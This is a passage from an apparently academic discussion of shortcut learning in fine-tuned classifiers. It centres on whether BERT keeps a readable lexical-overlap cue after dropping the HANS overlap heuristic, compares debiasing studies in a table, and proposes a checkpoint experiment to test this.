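The test is limited because tripling part of a vector can produce values that never occur in the network in practice, and because it uses each image's true label to choose the direction. But the tripling had little effect on networks trained with balanced data, which suggests that it doesn't cause shortcut errors in every classifier.

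The two-feature classifier described earlier suggests that a dropped shortcut may become harder to restore as training continues. Just after time 10, the classifier gets the counterexamples right by a tiny margin. Tripling the shortcut's value would raise its contribution to about 4.5, against 1.5 for the core feature, and the errors would return. By time 100, the same tripling gives 3.3 against 4.0, and the classifier still gets the counterexamples right. If BERT behaves similarly, a shortcut would be easiest to restore soon after the model drops it.

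### From debiasing to ordinary fine-tuning

None of these studies measures the cue in a masked language model before and after it drops the overlap heuristic during ordinary fine-tuning. They differ in how close they come:

| Study | Training | When the researchers measured | How reliance on the shortcut fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelson and Belinkov | Ordinary and debiased BERT | At the end | Debiasing |
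| Lyu and colleagues | Ordinary and debiased BERT | At the end, plus cue probes by epoch for ordinary BERT | Debiasing |
| Izmailov and colleagues | Ordinary and group-robust training, BERT and image models | By epoch | A new last layer or group-robust training |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Ordinary GPT-2, planted cue | At the end | Switching off heads |
| Sun and Troitskii | Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen and Gemma | At the end | Discarding weight changes |
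| Singh | Llama and Gemma on biased data | Every 10% of training | A penalty during training |
| Lu and Ji | Image models | At the end | Debiasing or unlearning |

Debiasing resembles the late stage of ordinary fine-tuning in that the model learns mainly from pairs where the shortcut fails. Focal loss does this by reducing the weight of examples that a weak model already gets right. In ordinary training, the counterexamples gain influence once the model fits the other examples. Neither loss penalises the model for encoding the cue, so it is reasonable to expect overlap to remain readable after BERT drops the heuristic without debiasing.

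The further increase in compression is less likely to carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, which has no weak model whose predictions the main model must divide out. Ordinary fine-tuning emphasizes counterexamples only temporarily, since they too lose influence once the model fits them. Debiasing results also provide little evidence about runs such as those of the smaller BERT in Bandel and colleagues' study, which stopped following the heuristic and ended up close to guessing.

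Variation between ordinary runs gives a more direct hint. Mendelson and Belinkov's five ordinary BERT models averaged 38.9% accuracy on the HANS overlap pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. Their overlap compression hardly varied, averaging 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If models dropped the heuristic by erasing the cue, the runs that relied less on the heuristic should have had noticeably lower compression. Five runs are too few to be conclusive, and each lasted only three epochs.

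Researchers could test this by measuring HANS accuracy and overlap compression at each checkpoint of a ten-epoch run on MNLI. To see whether the heuristic is easy to bring back, they could fine-tune the later checkpoints on a small sample without counterexamples. If a checkpoint returned to the heuristic in far fewer updates than a pretrained BERT with no earlier fine-tuning takes to learn it, that checkpoint would have kept the heuristic in a usable form.
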